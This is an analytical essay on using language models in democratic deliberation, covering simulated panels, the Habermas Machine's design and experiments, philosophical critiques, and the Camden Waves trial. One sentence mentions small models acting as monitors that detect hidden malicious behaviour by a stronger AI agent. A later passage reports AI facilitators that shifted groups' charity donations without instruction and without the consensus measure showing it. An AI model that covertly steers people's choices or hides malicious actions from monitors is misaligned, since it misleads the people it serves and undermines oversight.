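An obvious remedy is to give the agents different views from the start. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 runs, with two models and three of the topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss healthcare and Australia's energy future. For each topic, a program sorted the assembly members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A model turned each cluster's most distinctive ratings into a short description of a viewpoint, with no age, job or other personal details. Another model then predicted from the description which considerations it reflected. If the prediction was too far off, the first model wrote another description. Each of the five agents in a group received a different viewpoint.

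This raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The index fell by 0.058, a change well within what chance could produce. Similarity among the agents' considerations rose by 0.066 on the correlation scale, but their preferences hardly moved. Among the people who had debated the same topics, similarity rose by 0.077 for considerations and 0.104 for preferences.

Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjusted their considerations to suit their preferences, whereas people adjust their preferences to suit their considerations. The figures don't really support the claim about the agents. If the agents had been fitting their considerations to fixed preferences, the two should have become more consistent and the index should have risen.

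A simpler explanation, suggested by the prompts, is that agents kept their policy rankings because they were instructed to. Flechtner built the clusters from considerations alone so that agents would work out their own preferences, but the instructions for writing the viewpoints included stating which policies each one would support or oppose. The Fremantle agent that loved the old bridge, for example, had a description saying it opposed any widening or modernisation. Every agent was then instructed to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the surveys and the discussion. Similarly, Jang's agents stopped changing sides once a line in the prompt stated which side they were on.

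The groups were also more extreme than the assemblies. Each description used the ratings on which a cluster differed most from the average, and every cluster got one agent, even though on energy one cluster had a single member and another had 14. People might also struggle to find a shared logic in such a group. The pilot shows that adding diversity in this way didn't help, but a fairer test would let the agents change their minds and would represent viewpoints in proportion to how common they are.

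### Single models compared with people

Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri, who helped develop the index, had earlier used it on models one at a time. In 2025 they gave 54 models the surveys from 24 deliberations and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. A model scored well if it agreed with each person about policy as much as it agreed with that person about considerations. It didn't have to predict anyone's answers, and it could disagree with most of the group and still score highly, provided it linked considerations to policies in a way the group would recognise.

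In *The Deliberative Deficit*, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. People consistently outperformed 23 of the models, but the other 31 were roughly on a par with them. The people had just deliberated, whereas the models had seen neither the discussion nor the evidence presented to the group. Comparing the models with people who hadn't yet deliberated would have been fairer, and giving the models the transcripts would have better tested whether they can take in other people's reasons.

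Newer and larger models did not do systematically better, and neither did models that reason step by step. So it is risky to assume the problem will disappear as models improve at mathematics or programming, where training can reward answers a computer can check.

### A difference in fidelity or in kind

Flechtner concludes that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind", so a better model would not turn a simulated panel into a real one. Flechtner argues that deliberation gets its value from bringing different perspectives together. A group whose members think alike from the start lacks those different perspectives, even if its conversation sounds like real deliberation.

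That is a reasonable description of five copies of one model, but it does not follow for simulated panels in general. A later system could match the human figures on everything the study measured. Starting diversity is the easiest to change, since the pilot exceeded the human level with a few paragraphs of text. Elsewhere in the paper, Flechtner leaves the conclusion open to revision if models are trained differently, and would deny them the role of independent participants only until they close the gap. If better models could close it, the gap is in how faithfully the panels simulate human deliberation. In the meantime, Flechtner recommends using models as tools, for instance to translate, summarise information or suggest considerations that a member may have missed.

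It is unclear whether they will, and newer results are mixed. The models in Flechtner's study date from late 2025. Jang and colleagues got their monologue results from newer models such as GPT-6-sol, run without step-by-step reasoning, so a newer generation had not obviously solved the problem. However, their study did not use the index.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion among three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved the group's judgment beyond what combining their separate answers achieved. The models discussed four kinds of task: estimating a physical quantity, matching an expert verdict, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent, and forecasting. The individual models' judgments also improved. The gain depended on the models coming from different families.

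This is fairly strong evidence against any general claim that language models can't learn from one another. But each of those tasks had an answer to check against, so one model could correct another's mistake. An apprentice and a pensioner can give different weight to maturity and fairness without either being mistaken, and a model that is good at spotting errors may not be good at working out how such people could understand each other. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the same 1,980 runs and comes with DelibSim, an open version of the test that other researchers can use to try newer models on contested questions.

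Suppose a simulated panel passes the test. Its agents start out as varied as the members of a real assembly, the index rises by 0.10, and a control with monologues shows that the agents' replies to one another caused the rise. By Flechtner's own account, the test can rule out deliberation but can't establish it. The index records a pattern in survey answers, and a model might reproduce that pattern without the reasoning that produces it in people. Even so, the panel would be much better evidence of what an assembly might conclude than today's panels are, and a council could sensibly give it more weight.

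A simulated panel would still differ in kind from a real assembly, whatever its diversity or index score, because none of the people whose acceptance (D) requires would have been on it. When real assembly members change their minds, some of the people who will live under the decision have been persuaded of something.

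## How the Habermas Machine works and what its experiments found

An AI mediator collects people's views and drafts statements for them to judge. It does some of a chairperson's work, but real people still do the deliberating, and they can be persuaded or reject the statements. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They developed it mainly at Google DeepMind and tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. They named it after Habermas because he had proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

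### A session on the voting age

One of the questions in their collection was whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group, usually of five people, would discuss it like this:

1. Each member has five minutes to write down an opinion in private. These averaged 65 words and usually included a reason.
2. The machine uses the opinions to generate group statements, which are texts meant to express what the group has in common. Members rate and rank them, and the combined rankings determine a winner.
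3. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
4. The machine generates revised statements from the critiques, the opinions and the first winner. Members rate and rank these too.
5. Members choose between the winner of the first vote and the winner of the second.

The first winning statement might support lowering the voting age to 16 as long as schools teach more about politics. If a pensioner objects that this wording makes the change sound settled, the revised statement might say that the group is divided on the age but agrees on the teaching.

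Groups normally discussed three questions in an hour, spending about 15 minutes on each. Members knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they never saw each other's opinions or critiques. This method is known as caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. All the participants were adults, so no 16-year-old could take part in a discussion of whether 16-year-olds should vote.

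*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting. The statement that won the first vote mostly opposed compulsory voting. It also suggested that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them, an idea no member had proposed. By the end, four of the five members agreed that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth, who disagreed, had stopped taking part by the critique stage.

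### The simulated election

The machine combines two language models with a voting rule. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in 2022, that the researchers trained further. The generative model, with 70 billion parameters, drafts statements. The researchers trained it on drafts that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scores how much a member is likely to agree with a draft, based on the question, the member's opinion and, in the second round, the member's critique.

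The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings using the standard Bradley-Terry model. If one draft scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that the member prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

To produce a single group statement, the generative model writes 16 drafts. The reward model scores each draft for each member, and the machine converts each member's scores into a ranking. It then counts these predicted rankings as votes in a "simulated election" and shows the members only the winning draft. According to the LessWrong explainer, the machine normally repeats this process to produce four statements for members to rank. Predicted votes therefore eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts before the members themselves vote.

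The machine counts both predicted and real votes with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts and checks which one more members rank higher. A draft that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A places above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. Near-copies of a draft don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts.

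Suppose there are only three drafts about the voting age: A is for lowering it to 16, B is for a trial in local elections, and C is for keeping it at 18. The reward model predicts that three members would rank them A, B, C and that two would rank them B, C, A. This prediction is wrong for one of the first three members, who wrote warmly about 16-year-olds but would prefer to start with a trial.

| Comparison | Predicted votes | Actual preferences |
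|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 2–3 |
| A against C | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 5–0 |

A beats both of the others on the predicted votes and wins, although B should have won on the members' actual preferences. A single wrong prediction has removed the trial from the options, and the members don't know it was ever among them. They can rank A below the other statements they see or suggest a trial in a critique, but they can't vote for a draft the machine has already discarded.

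The voting rule also affects the result. If each ranking had given two points to the first choice and one to the second, B would have won 7 points to 6, even with the wrong predictions. A 2022 predecessor of the machine used other methods to combine predicted scores.

In effect, each member has a digital representative that votes on 16 drafts based on about 65 words of the member's opinion. Because only the order of the scores counts, a slight preference for a draft has the same effect as a strong one. The predictions helped on average. When Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the machine with parts removed, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. But a good average could hide worse predictions for some people. If the reward model were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, as Peng's digital twins were, those people's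 views would have less influence on what the group sees.

Real people can also do this filtering. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have since helped increase the number of notes rated helpful enough to show widely by 86%. In a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1% of AI-written notes were rated helpful, compared with 18.0% of human ones, though the AI's notes were posted later and so received fewer ratings. Raters judged 1.1% of the AI's notes unhelpful, and the rest received neither rating.

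X has a large pool of volunteers to share the reading, but each member of a group of five would have to read 64 drafts, or about 8,000 words, for every vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay on the machine, suggests a compromise in which members see the predictions about themselves and correct any that are wrong.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. The other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

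This experiment left out the critique round, so neither the human mediators nor the machine could revise their statements in response to objections. It therefore compared first drafts and doesn't show who would be better at handling objections, which is a large part of a mediator's job. The machine's statement was also the top-ranked of 16 drafts, whereas the mediator wrote just one.

The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. But members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

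The machine's 56 to 44 margin over amateurs is modest, and Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale, because the machine produced a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes, and no person could do the same job for a thousand opinions. However, they only tested groups of up to five people, so its performance in larger groups is a projection.

The critiques improved the statements. Across the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, after they had put in more work. To test this, 50 groups in another experiment wrote critiques as usual but then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher.

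Jang and colleagues tested simulated panels in a similar way, using sealed monologues that kept members from seeing what the others said, and the outcome changed little. People's critiques did change the Habermas Machine's statements, but this doesn't show that members influenced one another. They may have preferred the revised statement simply because it responded to their own critique.

### Whether groups became less divided

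Members used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and after the last. Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to calculate a group agreement index, the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. If nobody in a group of five is neutral, a 3–2 split scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. The index depends only on which side people are on, so it doesn't change when someone moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

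The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main experiments, an average of about eight. When one person changes sides and turns a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split, the index rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight is equivalent to one such change in every five group discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

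To test whether the index rose just because people learned what others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 other groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. The index did not rise in these groups, so seeing the opinions was not enough to raise it.

The experiment shows that groups converged more with the machine than when people only read each other's opinions. It didn't test the machine against ordinary discussion, because people in the comparison groups couldn't reply to each other, ask questions or answer objections, and they wrote no critiques. A real conversation might have brought them closer together or driven them further apart.

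The convergence may not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that members' views had converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the amateur human mediator's statement to the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause. The result also suggests that critiques are not essential, since there was no critique round. But the members had also seen the machine's statement, and those rounds may have involved groups or questions where agreement was easier.

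Participants also said after each round whether their view had changed. In 60.3% of cases they reported no change, in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in 4.6% they said it had changed in some other way. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So at least a quarter of the time, participants preferred the group statement even though they reported no change in their view. The statement may have expressed their view better than their own text did, or been broad enough to include it.

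The experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether people were responding to one another's reasons. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later ratings followed what the rest of the group had thought at the start. This could be because a good statement conveys other members' views in a form that people can accept, or because people who were already inclined to go along with the group both endorsed its statement and moved towards it.

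### Majority and minority views

Members disagreed at the start in 77% of the rounds in the main experiments. To see whose views the group statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, and placed each text on a line between one that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. They then worked out which mix of majority and minority opinions would fall at the same point as the group statement.

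The minority made up 29% of group members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size. Its weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues think this is because an initial statement that appeals to the majority draws critiques from the minority, which the revision then addresses.

This measure is rough. A text's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with its writer's rating of the position. It shows which way a text leans but not which reasons it contains, so a statement could lean towards the minority by the right amount and still leave out the minority's main argument. Averages can also hide what happens to a lone dissenter, and the similar mediator in Jarrett's study tended to disregard such a person's critique.

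The members themselves moved more towards the majority than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Exposure to more majority-leaning statements did not predict this shift, so repetition of the majority's position alone doesn't seem to explain it.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a website that recruits people for paid online studies. For a more representative sample, the researchers had the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, following the same procedure as before. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one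 had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, so members had only what they already knew and what they learned from the group statements.

The index rose again, and people endorsed the statements about as strongly as before. Since every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions:

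| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though chance could explain the rise.

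Groups that never met might move in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the machine nudged them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position also moved more towards it. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive, and a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in an assembly of this size.

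### Newer models and live facilitators

Chinchilla is now very old for a language model, and all of these experiments took place in 2023. No independent team seems to have repeated the full procedure since. A newer model would almost certainly write better drafts, but it might not be better at predicting which draft a particular person would choose. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024, on this prediction task, giving it instructions but no special training. According to the LessWrong explainer, it predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model, which had been trained on thousands of real rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so today's models may be able to match the reward model without that training.

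General-purpose models can also draft proposals that real groups accept. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) tested ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba with people discussing controversial topics in Greek. Participants accepted ChatGPT's proposals soonest, apparently because these stayed closest to their initial opinions. The other models needed four or five rounds of feedback before participants accepted theirs. A mediator may therefore get quick agreement by asking people to change their opinions very little.

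A mediator can also produce several statements instead of a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) builds on a method that produces a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion in proportion. Researchers had already used the method to summarise American views on personalised chatbots in five statements. A large enough minority gets its own statement instead of sharing a compromise statement with others. But the method still relies on a model to predict what people would think of statements they haven't seen.

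Several newer experiments let people talk to one another and give the AI a smaller role. The largest improvement came in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three discussed by text chat which of three candidates to hire. Each member had some information the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and, when it seemed useful, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak or argued against an early favourite. It did not draft a statement for the group to endorse, and it did not have the candidates' details or the correct answer. With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

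The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, although people preferred the group messages. Córdova and colleagues note that their task had a correct answer, and that the facilitator might not help with questions that have none. Whether 16-year-olds should vote depends partly on facts that people could pool, but also on how they weigh different values.

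AI can also help before people meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to discuss an issue straight away, after reflecting on it alone, or after reflecting with a chatbot that asked questions without pushing a view. The chatbot groups scored highest on the Discourse Quality Index, about 0.3 standard deviations above each of the others, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed. Their members also reported more empathy for people on the other side. A high score doesn't mean that anyone was persuaded, but members could give their reasons directly to one another, which the Habermas Machine's procedure doesn't allow.

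Other results are less encouraging. In a small test with 16 groups of three, *PTFA* (2025) found that an AI facilitator analyzed suggestions more deeply than the participants did but reduced their agreement with the final consensus, partly because it had trouble keeping to the planned phases of the discussion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study at Google DeepMind, also found no significant gain in consensus. In that study, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations among charities. One experiment compared three models as facilitators, and another compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. Groups usually agreed closely even without help, which left little room for improvement.

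Participants nonetheless preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support that impression, since people took slightly fewer turns when a facilitator was present and shared them no more equally. People who haven't tried such a system may be less keen on it. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey of 1,850 people in Germany, describes an "AI penalty", a lower willingness to take part in deliberation when AI is involved. Experiments with volunteers who have already agreed to use an AI mediator could easily miss this penalty.

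Parisi and colleagues also found that the facilitators affected where the money went. Groups with a facilitator gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, depending on the style of facilitation. This may be because the facilitators, according to the transcripts, often restated the splits people proposed, including unusual ones, and so made them seem more reasonable. The analysis was exploratory, and most charities showed smaller changes or none. But the facilitators had no instructions to favour any charity, and the measure of consensus did not reveal the shift, which was detectable only because some groups had no facilitator. The virtual assembly had no such groups, so a similar effect on its members' views about prisons or asylum would have been hard to detect.

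## Whether endorsing a drafted statement is reaching agreement

Suppose all five members of a group endorse the Habermas Machine's final statement on lowering the voting age to 16. They are real people who have each read the statement, could have ranked it last, and can still withdraw their endorsement. But they have heard from one another only through text written by a language model. Several critics doubt that people can reach an agreement this way, and the machine's designers have answered some of these doubts.

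### Members never answer one another

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine leaves people only to write down opinions and evaluate statements, and that they do both alone. Members can't defend their views to each other or test each other's views. He concludes that this isn't a deliberative process at all. If a member's view moves towards the group's, he thinks it's because the machine predicted what the member would find acceptable and showed it to them, not because a fellow citizen's argument persuaded them.

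A defender can reply that reasons still pass between members through the text, as they do in other caucus mediation. Suppose the pensioner writes in her critique that pupils would copy their teachers' politics, and the revised statement adds that schools must stay neutral. The apprentice now sees a consideration she hadn't thought of, and may rank the statement differently because of it. The designers also think people may be franker in private, when nobody in the group can judge them. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. They almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their minds.

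But members can't discuss a reason with the person who gave it. The apprentice can't ask the pensioner whether she has ever seen pupils copy a teacher, and the pensioner never finds out that the apprentice's teachers refused to discuss politics. Nobody has to defend the statement as a whole, either. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning text included an idea that no member had proposed, so no member could have explained where it came from. Extra rounds, which the designers say are possible, would allow something closer to a conversation, though the model would still determine how much of each message was passed on.

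The comparison with mediation also proves less than the defender needs. An employer and a union who settle through a mediator have reached an agreement, but each signs for its own reasons. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas called this a compromise and distinguished it from a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everybody. He considered compromises legitimate when the bargaining is fair and no solution serves everyone's interests equally. A statement that five people endorse could be a legitimate compromise in this sense, but we would need to know whether the same reasons convinced all five before calling it a consensus.

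The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports a talk at which Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people agree through reasoned argument or only refines what they already have in common. Michael Henry Tessler, who led the research, conceded part of the objection, calling the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggesting hybrid designs that would keep more of an ordinary discussion.

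### Aiming at agreement

The Habermas Machine's name reflects a reading of Habermas that some of his interpreters reject. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation, but asks what sort of agreement an artificial generator of consensus produces and whose moral views it includes. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas saw openness to agreement as a precondition of the right kind of discussion and never wanted people to organise deliberation around producing consensus.

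The difference is clearest when an argument settles nothing. If the apprentice and the pensioner argue seriously about the voting age, each has to allow that the other might convince her. Someone who has ruled this out is only trying to get her way, which Habermas would call strategic action. But both can be open to being convinced, talk for an hour and still disagree, and Habermas would not count that as a failure.

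Palomo Hernández supports this reading with Habermas's 2022 article on the public sphere. In it, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and said that political disputes let people improve their beliefs and get closer to correct solutions. He held that the outcome of a deliberation is only presumed to be rational, so citizens may always reopen it.

The designers were wrong to say that Habermas expected agreement to emerge, since he did not expect a real political debate to reach it. But agreement still mattered to him, because acceptability to everyone concerned remains the standard for judging norms under (D). Palomo Hernández goes too far when he suggests that Habermas attached no value to agreement as an outcome.

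The designers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean agreement on what to do. A statement can record that the group agrees on teaching politics in schools and disagrees on the voting age, which could set the agenda for the next meeting. They also say that a mediator should not force people into a shared position.

The machine can record a disagreement, but it isn't designed to search for one. Its training and its simulated election both favour drafts that members are likely to endorse. An acknowledgement that the group is split stays in only if members prefer it to smoother wording. The designers warn that using the machine to maximise endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little content.

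Palomo Hernández makes the stronger claim that the process cannot end without an agreement. It always ends with a winning text, but a text can win without the group agreeing on it. Three of the five members may rank it first while the other two dislike it, which their ratings would show. However, members cannot choose to have no group statement.

### Shared reasons or acceptable wording

Flechtner argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that there are two possible explanations when everyone rates the statement highly. The members may have engaged with one another's views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that people with different views could all tolerate. High ratings are compatible with both, so Flechtner calls the machine's success "underdetermined" rather than wrong.

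Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, raises a related doubt in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM). Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether members came to trust or respect each other more, so members could have agreed on wording without resolving their underlying conflict. The designers grant that their procedure mostly lacks the trust and empathy people can build face to face. They leave open whether a proposal needs these to be good, or to last once someone has to carry it out.

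Wording may account for some of the group statement's success, because participants in the experiments sometimes preferred it to their own text without reporting any change of view. That would be harmless if the statement simply expressed their view better.

Flechtner also objects, less persuasively, that the machine relies on a language model to predict rankings even though language models scored worse than people on the Deliberative Reason Index. Those were general-purpose models tested on their own answers, whereas the machine's reward model was trained to predict other people's choices.

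To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to measure more than endorsement. They could give members the surveys for the index before and after the session, as Flechtner recommends. Some groups would use the machine as usual. In others, each member would write an opinion and a critique, but the machine would draft that member's statements from their own words alone, as in a human version of Jang's sealed monologues. If members of the ordinary groups take in one another's reasons, the index should rise more for them than for people working alone. It should rise no more for them, despite high endorsement, if the machine has only found acceptable wording. Adding groups that talk for the same length of time without the machine would show how much of the benefit of conversation the machine provides.

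The index wouldn't show whether members read the same sentence differently, so the researchers should also ask members what the statement commits them to. Suppose all five endorse a text saying that 16-year-olds should vote "once schools are ready to prepare them". The researchers then ask each member whether this would permit the change before the next election. If three say yes and two say no, the members still disagree about the voting age even though they endorsed the same sentence.

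Even good results on these tests would leave some doubt. Flechtner points out that the index doesn't account for power or whether people feel that others recognise them as equals. And a mediator trained to raise the index might learn to produce the right pattern in the surveys while missing what the surveys can't capture.

### Who chooses the question and the rule

For their experiments, the designers wrote sample questions and had a language model generate more like them. They removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist views or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández thinks this let a company and its software decide what counts as political. One sample was about whether horoscopes are good for people to read, but he notes that there were no questions about regulating big technology companies. Another was about "further" increasing taxes on corporations, which may suggest that those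 taxes have already gone up a lot. The designers wanted divisive topics, so the list also tended to leave out matters that most people consider settled but a community might want to reopen.

Palomo Hernández concedes that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine. A group could bring its own questions. Organisers of human assemblies also choose the topic, usually without asking the members. But someone at an assembly can say that the question is the wrong one, and the others can discuss this immediately. A member who writes the same thing to the machine has to hope that the drafted statement includes it.

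The objective is harder to replace because it is built into how the machine selects statements. Palomo Hernández calls its standard of fairness utilitarian. That was true of the 2022 predecessor he cites, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, although its designers also tried a rule based only on the most dissatisfied member. The later machine counts rankings instead, which its designers prefer partly because nobody can then gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But this is also a choice about how much each member's preferences should count, and the members have no say in it.

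His deeper complaint, which applies to any such rule, is that voting takes people's preferences as given, whereas deliberation is supposed to give them a chance to work out what their preferences should be. The critique round partly provides that chance, since members have to think about a text that includes other people's concerns, but each member does so alone.

### Whom an agreement of five or 200 people binds

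A new voting age would also apply to people outside the five-member group and the 200-member virtual citizens' assembly, and those people have accepted nothing. One could reply that the 200 matched the population, so anyone who was absent had people like them in the assembly.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects this answer in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), with an argument that isn't about AI. Selection by lot makes a mini-public resemble the population at the start. Its members then hear evidence, argue and change their minds, as intended, and by the end their views no longer match those of the people outside. A citizen who wasn't there can't tell whether she would have joined the majority or the minority. Treating the panel's conclusion as a decision requires what Lafont calls blind deference, because the citizen has to obey it without having heard the arguments and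 can't vote the panel out as she could her member of parliament.

Many panel members in the Shin-Kori poll were undecided at first, and support for both sides grew. An undecided Korean who was not on the panel therefore could not have known from the result which side she would have taken had she taken part.

Lafont would keep mini-publics, because when an informed panel disagrees with the general public, its report can prompt the public to debate the question itself. The machine's designers similarly describe its statements as proposals for people to discuss, change or reject, and don't intend the system to produce binding policies.

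The machine's short statements, however, provide rather little material for a public argument. Someone who sat on an ordinary assembly can tell her neighbours which argument changed her mind and how the other side responded to it. A member of a machine-mediated group can explain her own vote, but she knows the other members only through the group's text.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours decision-making by randomly selected citizens, hopes that AI can reduce the need for deference by letting far more people deliberate. Palomo Hernández describes two forms Landemore has proposed, massive online deliberation and a large number of rotating mini-publics. Landemore accepts that people would have to give up the ideal of "all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and settle for an approximation.

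The machine's designers have sketched how such an approximation might work for 1,000 residents. The residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the ten clusters together. The designers argue that this is easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions, because residents could inspect the statements at every level.

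A minority's objection could still be lost between the first stage and the second. Suppose two people at every table share an objection, and each table's statement leaves it out. The second stage would then start from 100 statements that all omit an objection held by 200 residents. The residents might notice, but they would need a right to send the statement back.

Mass participation would only partly answer Lafont. Each resident would have a say at one table but would still have to trust the results of 99 discussions she hadn't heard. If all 1,000 residents voted on the final text after seeing the reasons for and against it, she would no longer be deferring, but then it would be the vote that settled the matter. Palomo Hernández adds that scale depends on more than numbers. Parties, unions and other organised groups could carry an argument from a small forum to the wider public, but they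 have no role in the machine's procedure.

### The Waves trial in Camden

The British think tank Demos has been testing a different way to combine numbers with discussion, called Waves, with money from Google's philanthropic arm. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the first trial, in which residents of the London borough considered the future of social care for adults. It had four phases:

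1. In September and October 2025, more than 1,200 residents wrote online what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. They also said whether they agreed with a random selection of other people's answers.
2. In November and December, 41 of them met online three times. The organisers had invited 50 people, chosen at random to reflect the borough from nearly 800 who had expressed interest. They heard from experts, talked in small groups and came up with 71 ideas for action.
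3. In January and February 2026, more than 550 residents read a summary of the discussion so far and said what the panel should consider next.
4. In February and March, 30 of the 41 came back for another 12 hours. They drafted a set of expectations for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government.

Members of this panel could question each other, which members of a Habermas Machine group cannot do. In part of the second phase, they talked in audio rooms without a human facilitator, while software nudged people who hadn't spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. As the organisers reshuffled the groups, people raised ideas from earlier conversations without prompting and could explain the reasons for them.

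Talking has its own drawbacks. One participant told Demos that two others had hardly said a word, apparently because they were nervous. The Habermas Machine collects a written opinion from every participant, including shy people. Even so, in the Camden panel's discussions without facilitators, between 83% and 93% of the panel, depending on the session, felt they had been able to share their views.

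The technology did less than its designers had hoped. The software for the large online phases could predict how residents would vote on answers they hadn't seen, much as the Habermas Machine does, but Camden Council set these predictions aside because of unresolved technical questions. The audio platform ran votes to eliminate the least popular ideas, but each person discussed only some of the 71 ideas, and the council decided that the resulting ranking lacked depth. Hardly anyone used a chatbot that answered questions from trusted documents. The panel met on Zoom for the last phase.

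The panel set its own threshold for consensus at 73% support. Its expectations received between 83% and 97% support. If all 30 members voted each time, between 25 and 29 people supported each expectation, and 22 were needed. Everyone who answered the evaluation felt that the process had taken their views into account, and 83% said their perspective had changed a lot.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the discussion caused the agreement. The trial had no comparison group, and 11 of the 41 members didn't return for the final phase, which the council attributes mainly to changes in their lives. Some points may also have been easy to agree on. The headings include "Act Respectfully & With Kindness" and "Fair & Sustainable Funding", and few people would vote against either. Flechtner's question about acceptable wording therefore applies both to a machine and to people talking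 on Zoom.

Camden had one good safeguard against empty wording. Each expectation had to state why it mattered and how residents would know it had been met. Two people who both want fair funding may find they disagree when they have to describe what it would look like.

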